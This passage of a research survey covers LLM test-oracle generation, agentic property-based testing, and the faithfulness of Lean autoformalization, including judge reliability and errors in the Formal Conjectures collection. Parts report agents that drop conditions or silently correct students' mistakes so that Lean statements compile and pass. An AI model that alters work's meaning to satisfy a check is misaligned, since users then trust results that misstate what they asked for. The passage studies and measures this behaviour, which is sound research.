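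In a third experiment, which the researchers call a deliberately adverse stress test, they let faults and their tests accumulate, with up to 24 faults in the code at once. The other faults changed a test's verdict in only 55 of 44,974 runs. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The developers' tests caught 14% to 30%, or at most 34% to 57% counting failures that the researchers couldn't trace to a single fault.

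The faults were small, mechanical changes, such as a different operator or constant, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger one might notice more faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass. The study can't separate the model's own tendency to copy the code from the effect of that instruction. Independent replication would help, since Mike Papadakis of the University of Luxembourg coauthored all four papers discussed so far in this section.

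### Giving the model more context

Hiding the code works only if something else describes what the code should do. Sometimes the best available description is in the code's own names and comments. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) studied how much of the code a model needs to see when it has no separate description.

The study used 36 real bugs from open-source Java projects. One was in jsoup, an HTML-processing library that keeps a list of permitted tags and attributes. A method for copying this list did not copy everything, so a later change to the original could also change the copy. The comment above the method was "Deep copy", which means the two lists should be independent. A model could have written the right assertion from the comment, but if it relied on the code, it might have written one that accepted the buggy behavior.

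For each bug, the researchers took a test that exposed it, removed the assertions and asked StarCoder or GPT-4o-mini to write new ones. The prompt contained the rest of the test, either alone, with the faulty method, or with the whole faulty class. An answer counted as correct if the completed test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

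| What the model saw | Compiled | Correct | Correct among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 49.4% | 40.7% | 83% |
| Test and method | 59.2% | 40.4% | 68% |
| Test and class | 76.3% | 53.6% | 70% |

Showing the model the whole class raised the share of correct answers by 13 points, mainly because more of the tests compiled when the model had the class's method names and arguments. Among the tests that compiled, the share of correct answers was highest when the model had not been shown the code. This fits the finding that seeing faulty code leads to wrong expected values, although the tests that compiled without the code may also have been easier. Bodicoat and colleagues did not test showing the model the names, argument types and comments of a class without the code inside its methods, which could perhaps give both benefits.

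Their setup also favored the models. Every test already contained the input that triggers the bug, which a real tool would first have to find. Developers had written the tests, so the names may have revealed the intended result. The researchers did not ask for assertions about code without bugs, so they could not measure false alarms.

### Generated properties that find real bugs

Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding the test. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had already built an agent that does this (*Agentic Property-Based Testing*, 2025), and it found bugs in widely used software.

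A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a violation. For `days_between`, one rule is that adding the result to the start day must give the end day. The faulty function breaks this rule for days 3 and 5, because 3 + (−2) is 1, not 5. No one has to supply the expected result for each input, so there is no observed value to copy. A rule can still be too weak to expose the fault. For example, swapping the two days should reverse the sign of the result, and the faulty function satisfies that rule.

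The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, reads a package's documentation and source code. It is instructed to test only properties that have explicit support in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the test or the code is wrong, then either corrects the test or writes a bug report.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports at a cost of about $5.56 each. Claude Opus 4.1 also scored the reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top 80% by score and judged that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share for all 984 reports may be lower, since the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. The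 reviewers' initial agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31), and they settled their differences by discussion. Of the 21 reports that received the top score on an improved scale, 18 were valid.

The researchers reported five of the bugs, and developers accepted fixes for three of them:

- A NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones.
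- A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service should have split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time.
- A function in the tokenizers library produced color codes without a closing parenthesis.

The agent had read the source code in all these cases, so a model that sees the code does not always copy its mistakes. The study differed from the earlier experiments in several ways, including the model, the use of documentation and properties, and the handling of failed tests. It does not show which difference mattered most or how many bugs the agent missed.

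An earlier study by Vikram and colleagues (2023), which Maaz and colleagues cite, had less success turning documentation into property-based tests. Of the best model's tests, 41% ran without error and passed on the existing code. The tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

Some of the agent's reports were wrong because it had misunderstood what the developers intended. It reported that the dateutil library's function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. In the requests library, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary because of its name and because it was built on the dictionary class. It didn't, but a developer had already explained in response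 to an earlier report that it was never meant to.

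## Textbook theorems translated into Lean

Lean can check only the form of a theorem statement. It rejects undefined names and meaningless expressions, such as the sum of a number and a set. A statement that passes this check *compiles*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three translations of one textbook sentence, all of which compile.

The sentence is the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 including both end points. With more descriptive names, version A is:

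```
theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ} (compact : IsCompact K)
    (nonempty : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The assumptions come before the last colon. The claim after it is that K contains a point x such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K, which is what the theorem means.

Version B leaves out the assumption that K is nonempty. The empty set is compact but contains no point where a function could attain its maximum, so Version B is false and therefore unprovable.

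Version C keeps all the assumptions but swaps "some x" and "every y" in the claim. It only requires that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is always true, because x can be y itself. It would be true even for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum.

Version B is too strong, since even the textbook proof fails for it, and version C is too weak. A failed proof might lead someone to the error in version B, but version C has a very short proof, so its error is easier to miss. Researchers use the term *misformalization* for a statement like this, which is valid in form but doesn't express what the author meant.

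The condition that the set be nonempty is also missing from the English sentence, so version B is the more literal translation. Mathematicians add the condition without thinking.

Mohammad and Sheikh report a pilot study in which 19% of an autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis had at least one error of meaning. They don't name the system and describe the pilot only briefly, so the figure is a rough indication. They also altered correct Lean statements by fixed rules, for example by swapping quantifiers or dropping an assumption, and compared ways of detecting the changes. Checking whether the statement compiled caught 11.4% of the altered statements, trying to prove it caught 41.2%, and an LLM judge caught 63.3%. (In their abstract, they give 41.2% as the figure for compiling.)

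The researchers' own method caught 89.6%. It derives consequences from the English text and tests whether they also follow from the Lean statement. For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. If a translation drops the word "closed", it implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false. The score may be too high because the method looks for the same kinds of error that the researchers introduced.

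### 227 statements and two judges

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measures how many translations that compile are unfaithful. It uses 227 statements from four open-source university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, and a statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no reference translation to compare with.

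Eight systems translated the theorem statements into Lean, with a placeholder where each proof would go. Seven had one attempt per statement: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models trained to translate mathematics into Lean, and two trained to prove theorems. The eighth was an agent in which GPT-5.2 could request a draft from one of the translation models, search Lean's main library (Mathlib), and try to compile its work.

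The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. To test this rule, they had people review some of the agent's outputs and a sample of outputs from Harmonic's Aristotle system. One expert reviewed the agent's accepted outputs. Three reviewers scored the rest, and the majority decided each case.

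| Outputs reviewed | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: accepted (random sample) | 67 | 3 |
| Agent: compiled but rejected (all) | 13 | 54 |
| Aristotle: accepted | 44 | 2 |
| Aristotle: compiled but rejected | 3 | 4 |

The rule rarely accepted an unfaithful translation but rejected some faithful ones. In one case, Gemini gave a grade of 5 to a statement about contractible spaces that every human reviewer accepted.

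The human labels are also uncertain. On 69 rejected outputs, pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time, with a kappa of at most 0.27. Some disagreements were about what the Lean version must state explicitly. One exercise asks for a proof that a map is an injective homomorphism, but the Lean version claims only injectivity because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two of three reviewers rejected this version. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful outputs, including one that was false because it lacked the assumption a ≤ b. Two of the four reviewers were also authors of the paper.

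### The gap between compiling and faithful

The agent produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). They rejected the other 67, a gap of 29.5 percentage points. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the rejected statements were unfaithful, which accounts for 23.8 points of the gap. If the sample of accepted outputs was typical, about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful, slightly more than the judges accepted.

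Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed the other seven systems' rejections in place of people, and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, then checked its conclusions. The models decided whether the translation was unfaithful, the judge was mistaken or the textbook statement was defective. In a trial on the 69 rejections that people had labeled, this review flagged 47 of the 57 translations labeled unfaithful and 4 of the 12 labeled faithful. Lean confirmed that two of those four were unfaithful.

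The last column of the table uses the human labels for the agent and the model review for the others. Three of the systems were tested on 217 statements instead of 227.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Difference (points) | Part due to unfaithful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
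| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The agent had the largest difference partly because so many of its outputs compiled. A statement that doesn't compile can't mislead anyone, and three quarters of GPT-5.2's single attempts didn't compile. Among the outputs that compiled, the judges rejected 17% for GPT-5.2 with one attempt, 34% for the agent and 70% for Goedel-Prover. Goedel-Prover was trained to prove statements supplied by others, so its poor translations are less surprising. Many of the errors from the one-attempt systems were obvious, such as statements that are true by definition or assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

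### A group that contains only the zero matrix

Some of the agent's errors were much harder to see. One exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set G of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The usual proof takes any matrix A in G. Its inverse A⁻¹ is also in G, so G must contain their product A·A⁻¹, which is the identity.

The agent's Lean version treats inverses differently from the exercise, although the two appear to match exactly. It assumes that G is closed under products and inverses, and it claims that the identity is in G. In ordinary mathematics, a *singular* matrix has no inverse, so A⁻¹ is undefined. Mathlib's inverse function, however, has to return something for every matrix, and it returns the zero matrix for singular ones.

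Now let G contain only the zero matrix:

- G is nonempty.
- G is closed under products, because 0·0 = 0.
- G is closed under inverses, because Mathlib defines 0⁻¹ as 0.
- G does not contain the identity matrix (unless the matrices have no rows at all).

The Lean statement is therefore false. The exercise calls G a matrix group, which implies that all its matrices are invertible, but the translation omits that condition. GPT-5.2 graded the translation 6 and Gemini graded it 10, while the human reviewers graded it 10, 5 and 2. A reader who compares the symbols with the text but doesn't know Mathlib's convention has no reason to object.

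In another exercise, an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and maps every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. For each loop, the agent's version required only that *some* loop can shrink to a point. A loop that never leaves its starting point always can, so the second condition excluded nothing and the theorem implied that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. This is false for g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0.

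### What compiler feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each of the agent's three tools contributed. They ran the agent on all 227 statements with every combination of tools, then averaged the effect of adding each tool to the four possible combinations of the other two. Compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled from 23.8% to 89.4% when the agent had no other tools, and from 53.3% to 87.2% when it had both of the others. The average gain over all four comparisons was 49.3 percentage points.

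| Tool | Compiled (points) | Accepted (points) | Compiled but rejected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Search | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft from a translation model | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Compiler feedback was by far the most useful tool, but 22.1 of the 49.3 points it added came from statements that the judges rejected for their meaning. Used alone, it raised the number of accepted statements from 45 to 127 and the number of rejected ones from 9 to 76. People did not review most of the rejected statements, and some of them were probably faithful.

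The agent's stopping rule helps to explain this, because a run ended as soon as a statement compiled. The prompt also asked the model to check that the statement was faithful, but nothing enforced this. An error message shows the model what failed to compile, and the model can fix that by changing a type or dropping a condition, even if this changes the statement's meaning.

Feedback created a smaller gap, 11.0 points, when Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled the same tools. The judges accepted 64.8% of the statements.

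Adding search to compiler feedback reduced the number of rejected statements from 76 to 57, but accepted statements rose only from 127 to 132, because fewer statements compiled. The net gain of five came from 30 statements that became acceptable and 25 that stopped being so. The agent produced an acceptable translation of 175 of the 227 statements with at least one of the eight combinations, compared with 132 with the best single combination, but a user would still need a reliable way to pick the right translation.

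When the agent had compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of results from runs of one or two steps but 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so the repairs may not have caused the decline.

### Newer models, older judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available. The table's results for GPT-5.2's own translations are also based on GPT-5.2's judgment alone.

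| Result for 227 statements | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 (23.8%) | 214 (94.3%) | 218 (96.0%) |
| Accepted | 47 (20.7%) | 189 (83.3%) | 189 (83.3%) |
| Compiled but rejected | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| Rejected and classed as unfaithful | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the improvement comes from writing Lean that compiles. GPT-5.2 accepted about 87% of the compiling statements from each of the three models, but the newer models may still differ from the old one in faithfulness, because the reasons for rejection were different. The two reviewing models classed 5 of GPT-5.2's 7 rejected outputs as unfaithful, and only 4 of the newer models' 54.

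Of the other 50 rejections, the review attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements and 7 to both. In one statement, GPT-6 Astra wrote a permutation that moves three objects in a cycle as a product of two swaps. GPT-5.2 objected that this product gives the reverse cycle, but a check in Lean showed that Astra was right.

GPT-5.2 also graded equivalent statements differently. In ten cases, it accepted one new model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other new model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of these cases, so this evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 gave one translation a 10 and the other a 2.

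Some textbook statements are false as written, for instance because they overlook empty spaces. They raise the same difficulty as the missing "nonempty" in the extreme value theorem. For three of these statements, Opus added the missing condition and Astra translated the words literally. GPT-5.2 accepted the literal translations and rejected the corrected ones. For a fourth statement, it did the opposite.

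Opus made the clearest real error. The exercise was to count the groups with n elements, treating groups with the same structure as one. Because of a default setting in Lean, the translation compared all the groups using the same multiplication, so the count was always 1. The correct count for n = 4 is 2.

Four errors in 54 rejections do not give an error rate for the new models, because nobody reviewed the 378 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and some of those may be unfaithful too. The textbooks are public on GitHub, so the models may have seen the statements in training. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations along with the others in the first stage, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In the earlier trial, the review missed about one unfaithful output in six. If it was equally reliable here, the true number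 among the 54 rejections would be about five, but the errors of stronger models may be harder to find.

### When most rejections are false alarms

Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a formula that doctors use to interpret medical tests. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 compiling translations from a weak system, 30% of them unfaithful, and 1,000 from a strong system, 1% of them unfaithful.

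| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations rejected | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Faithful translations rejected | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| All rejections | 340 | 108 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

The judge is equally good in both cases, but the strong system's output contains few errors for it to find and many faithful translations that it could wrongly reject.

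In general, let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful translations that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful translations that it rejects. Real errors make up e(1−m) of all compiling translations that the judge rejects or accepts, and false alarms make up (1−e)f. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

e(1−m) / [e(1−m) + (1−e)f].

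This falls below one half when e(1−m) < (1−e)f, or equivalently when e < f / (1−m+f). If f and m are both 10%, that happens when the error rate e is below 10%.

A judge like this greatly overstates a strong system's errors. In the example, it rejects 10.8% of the strong system's translations, although only 1% are unfaithful. It can still rank systems correctly if f and m are the same for all of them, but they may not be. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 7.9% of the agent's faithful translations. For the two newer models, the comparable figures were at least 11.3% and 12.1%, including rejections caused by defective textbook statements.

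More judging did not eliminate the mistaken rejections. When GPT-5.2 graded each of the 54 rejected outputs five more times, 37 of the 50 mistaken or doubtful rejections remained, so most of them were not random. Counting only outputs that Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected raised the share of real errors from 7% to 12%. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions hardly changed its verdicts. For strong systems, a rejection is weak evidence that the translation is wrong, though it is still a reason for a person to check it.

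### Translating mistakes without correcting them

A textbook theorem is usually true, so a model that changes a translation until it makes sense may well arrive at the intended meaning. But a student's proof may contain mistakes, and a faithful translation has to keep them. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking proofs that students write in ordinary language. The system translates each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove the statement, and marks the step green if it succeeds. Another model translates the Lean statement back into English, and the student sees this version next to the original step.

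The researchers tested LeanSide in a university linear algebra course. Experts reviewed the proofs from 23 study sessions. The system unfaithfully translated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%).

In 12 cases, the system had corrected the student's mistake. Suppose a student writes xx instead of xᵀx, where x is a column of n numbers and xᵀ is the same numbers in a row. The product xx is undefined for n greater than 1, so the Lean statement doesn't compile. The system returns the error message to the model, which adds the missing ᵀ. The corrected statement compiles, the proof succeeds, and the system marks the student's wrong step as correct.

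The prompt instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but with a mistake like this one, the model can't both do that and produce a statement that compiles. The system would have to report the failure to compile as the student's error instead of trying to repair it.

Compiler feedback is probably not the only cause of such corrections. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number or symbol in written proofs and asked seven models to translate the altered proofs into Lean. In one proof, which rewrote 4 as 2², they changed the 2² to 5². ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs, still wrote 2². With unclear cases excluded, ProofBridge kept 42% of such changes and ProofFlow, another system built for this purpose, kept 26%. The other five models kept 6% on average and restored the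 original in nearly all other cases.

Models kept more of Gui and colleagues' changes to theorem statements than of their changes to proofs. Even when the statement was changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of clear cases. It may have recognized the problems, which came from well-known collections. An LLM judge decided whether each change had survived, and the prompts asked for Lean that compiles. Four of the seven models had been trained to prove theorems, not to translate proofs, so their results are weak evidence about systems designed to translate faithfully.

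LeanSide's translation back into English makes these corrections visible. The model that writes it is given only the Lean code, so it can't copy the student's words. In 11 rounds of revision, students found their own mistake because the English version differed from what they had written. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, although most of the students studied computer science and may have been better than other users at spotting differences.

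In three cases, students did not notice that the system's translation had changed their meaning, and their next revision did not help. This usually happened when the step was marked green, because students looked first at the steps with error messages. Guo and colleagues required students to confirm every translation before submitting a proof, but most did so only after all the errors were gone. By then, an unfaithful translation of an early step could have caused later steps to fail.

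## Errors in a public collection of formalized research problems

A textbook theorem has a known proof that can expose errors in its Lean statement, but an open problem has no such proof. The AI company Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of such problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, counts 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 are research problems that mathematicians have already solved, mostly without a formal proof. The other 2,994 are simpler, and most test definitions. Nearly half of all statements come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website.

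People wrote the early statements by hand, and outside experts audited the first set before its release in May 2025. Contributors now write most new statements with AI tools, but someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics still has to review each one. The paper doesn't separate human errors from model errors. Its figures therefore measure the errors that remain after careful human work and review, not the error rate of models.

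### Six types of error

The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations, which they sort into three levels. At the *translation* level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean statement doesn't match it. At the *underspecified* level, the text is accurate but leaves something out. At the *source* level, the text differs from what its author meant.

| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
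|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently than the writer expected | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation differs from its counterpart on paper | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A quantifier or connective is wrong, or a stated condition is missing | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The text relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
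| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as later texts repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The original text contains a mathematical mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

The Lean version of Erdős Problem 1054 contained a *syntactic* error. The problem is to determine whether a ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values, written "lim sup f(n)/n = ∞". A misplaced parenthesis moved "= ∞" inside the limit, so the question in Lean became whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible for a ratio of two whole numbers.

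Many *semantic* errors involve Lean's natural numbers, which include 0 but no negative numbers, so that 2 − 3 equals 0. One definition required the number of elements that a group can reach in n steps to be at most C·nᵈ for every n. At n = 0, this bound is 0 for any positive d, but the count is 1 because the identity is reached in 0 steps. Another definition, for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including the powers above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

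The Lean version of Erdős Problem 944 had a *misrepresentation* error. The problem asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with certain properties. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices before k and r, so the graphs for every k and r had to use the same set.

An *implicit convention* caused an error in the formalization of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of one set and a member of the other must be composite, meaning a product of two smaller numbers. Green meant this for large N, but the Lean version covered every N. The claim fails for N = 1, where both sets can be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

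One of the *reporting* errors is in Erdős Problem 918, which is about coloring the vertices of an infinite graph so that neighbors differ. In a 1968 paper that Erdős co-wrote, the problem requires that certain subgraphs need at most ℵ₀ colors (the number of whole numbers). A 1969 paper by Erdős omits "at most", which changes the requirement to exactly ℵ₀ colors. No graph can satisfy that if it applies to all subgraphs, because a subgraph without edges needs only one color.

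The only *mathematical* error was in Erdős Problem 728. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where a and b are not small compared with n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. As written, a = b = n is a solution for large n, because both products equal n!·n!. The corrected version also requires a + b − n to be below a larger multiple of log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system that solves the problem with upper and lower limits of this kind.

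Of the 291 errors, 252 (87%) arose in translation. The table counts only errors that someone found and fixed, so it overstates the share of any type that is easy to notice.

### An audit of 100 statements

To compare provers, the maintainers drew a random sample of 100 statements that were not open problems and froze their wording. They later audited the sample by hand and with language models, and found 14 unfaithful statements:

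- Seven had a slightly different meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones.
- Four could not be proved as stated.
- Three claimed less than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

The maintainers call 14% a lower bound, since the audit may have missed some errors. It is about half the error rate among the GPT-5.2 agent's textbook translations that compiled, but the two samples differ too much for a close comparison. Of the 100 audited statements, 50 were research problems. Another 43 were tests or basic facts about definitions, and nearly all statements of these kinds in the collection have a Lean proof. If few of the 14 errors were among those 43, the rate for research problems would be well above 14%. The audit also included no open problems, which are the hardest to check.

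These errors have had little effect on the scores so far. The four unprovable statements limit a perfect prover to 96%, but the best system in the paper's tests, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools, reached 68%. The maintainers correct errors only in the next version of the sample, so that results for the same version remain comparable.

### Provers as auditors

Automated provers also help find errors. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. In Green's problem, for example, a prover can refute the statement just by trying N = 1. AlphaProof also checks new submissions before the maintainers accept them, and a person inspects any claimed solution to an open problem.

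Provers outside Google DeepMind have found errors too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) that Aristotle exposed a missing assumption in Erdős Problem 56 and, in Problem 480, a condition that applied to m instead of n.

An easy proof reveals that a statement is too weak only if people expected the proof to be hard, as they do with open problems. A short proof of a routine lemma surprises nobody, even if the lemma is weaker than it should be.

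A prover is also unlikely to expose a wrong statement that is about as hard as the correct one. Half of the errors in the audit were of this kind. Even a false statement can escape notice if its disproof is hard to find. AlphaProof made ten attempts at each of the 100 audited statements in each of two settings and disproved none, although four were unprovable.

The maintainers therefore encourage contributors to add small theorems that test each new definition. A test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have failed under the faulty definition of such polynomials. The collection contains 2,144 such test statements, and 98% have proofs.

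When a problem's answer is a number, contributors now also declare the answer's type separately, so that a solver can't change the question by choosing a convenient type. For example, suppose a Lean statement leaves a blank for the value of 1/2 · 2. The answer 1 is correct if the numbers are fractions, but 0 is also correct if they are natural numbers, because 1/2 then rounds down to 0. A person still has to judge whether an answer is informative, because Lean can't check this.

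### Erdős Problem 124

A correctly written Lean statement can still have an easy proof. Erdős Problem 124 concerns a set of integers, all at least 3, that serve as bases. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases that uses each power of each base at most once. For example, 15 = 3 + (4 + 1) + 7, where the 1 is 4⁰.

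In November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean. The statement in Formal Conjectures contained an assumption that the maintainers had not intended, but the proof didn't use it.

The solution turned out to be short. List all the powers of all the bases in order of size, with a separate 1 for each base. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries in such a list if the list starts with 1 and each later entry x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it. To check this condition, let dᵐ be the smallest power of d that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

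1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

A harder version, which goes back to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), allows only powers from dᵏ upward, for some k of at least 1. This excludes 1 from the list, so this argument fails. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. The collection's page on the problem, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, now states the two versions as separate theorems.

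Mathematicians disagreed about what Aristotle had achieved. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat site whether the result was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then judged that the proof solved a problem Erdős had actually posed, in two collections from 1997, but apparently contributed nothing to the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. However, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

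Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. If it is one, the error was in the source, because Erdős himself had asked the easier question. Comparing the Lean statement with his 1997 text would not have revealed the error.

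### Erdős Problem 978

In another case, attempts to formalize a question led to corrections to its informal wording. Problem 978 concerns polynomials with integer coefficients, such as n⁴ + 2, that do not factor into simpler ones. For such a polynomial f of degree k, the question was whether infinitely many values f(n) are *(k−2)-power-free*, meaning that no (k−2)th power greater than 1 divides them. For degree 4, this means that no square greater than 1 divides f(n).

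Taken literally, the question has easy counterexamples. One is

f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 4.

A product of four consecutive integers is a multiple of 4, so every value of f is a multiple of 4 and none is squarefree. The case of degree 3 also fails, because f(n) would have to be free of first powers. Only 1 and −1 meet that condition, and a polynomial of degree 3 takes these values only finitely many times.

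Experts knew that such questions need a further condition. In *On the power free values of polynomials* (2010, first published in 1967), Hooley discusses a related theorem by Erdős about (k−1)th powers. He calls it an "obvious necessary condition" that no such power greater than 1 divides every value of f. But the wording of Problem 978 included no such condition.

The Lean statement changed in stages. The first column of results comes from Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page as of March 2026, the second from the May version of that page, and the third from the new informal wording in *Formal Conjectures*.

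| Condition | March | May | New informal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree k | above 2 | above 3 and not a power of two | above 3 and not a power of two |
| No prime power with this exponent divides every value | k−1 | k−1 | k−2 |

The March version still allowed the counterexample of degree 4, because f(0) = 4 is not divisible by any cube greater than 1. The May version excluded degree 4 and also required f to have a positive leading coefficient, but it was still false. Take the polynomial

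f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.

The polynomial has degree 5, so infinitely many of its values would have to be cube-free. But every value is divisible by 8, which is 2³. The May condition excluded only polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same fourth power, and it allowed this one because no fourth power greater than 1 divides f(0) = 8. The new wording uses the exponent k−2, which excludes this polynomial. It also excludes all polynomials of degree 4, including n⁴ + 2, which the collection covers as a separate question.

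### Statements that predate the proof

People who announce a result and also write its formal statement may adjust the statement until their proof fits. They can't do this with a statement that someone else wrote earlier. In 2026, mathematicians checked two newly announced results against existing statements in Formal Conjectures. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps have an inverse. The other was a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only technical details such as imports and notation.

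An existing statement can still be wrong, and anyone who reuses it may copy the error. For a benchmark of Erdős problems, the research institute Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 conjectures from the collection and translated the other 18 automatically. Bloom reviewed each translation.

### Checking other benchmarks automatically

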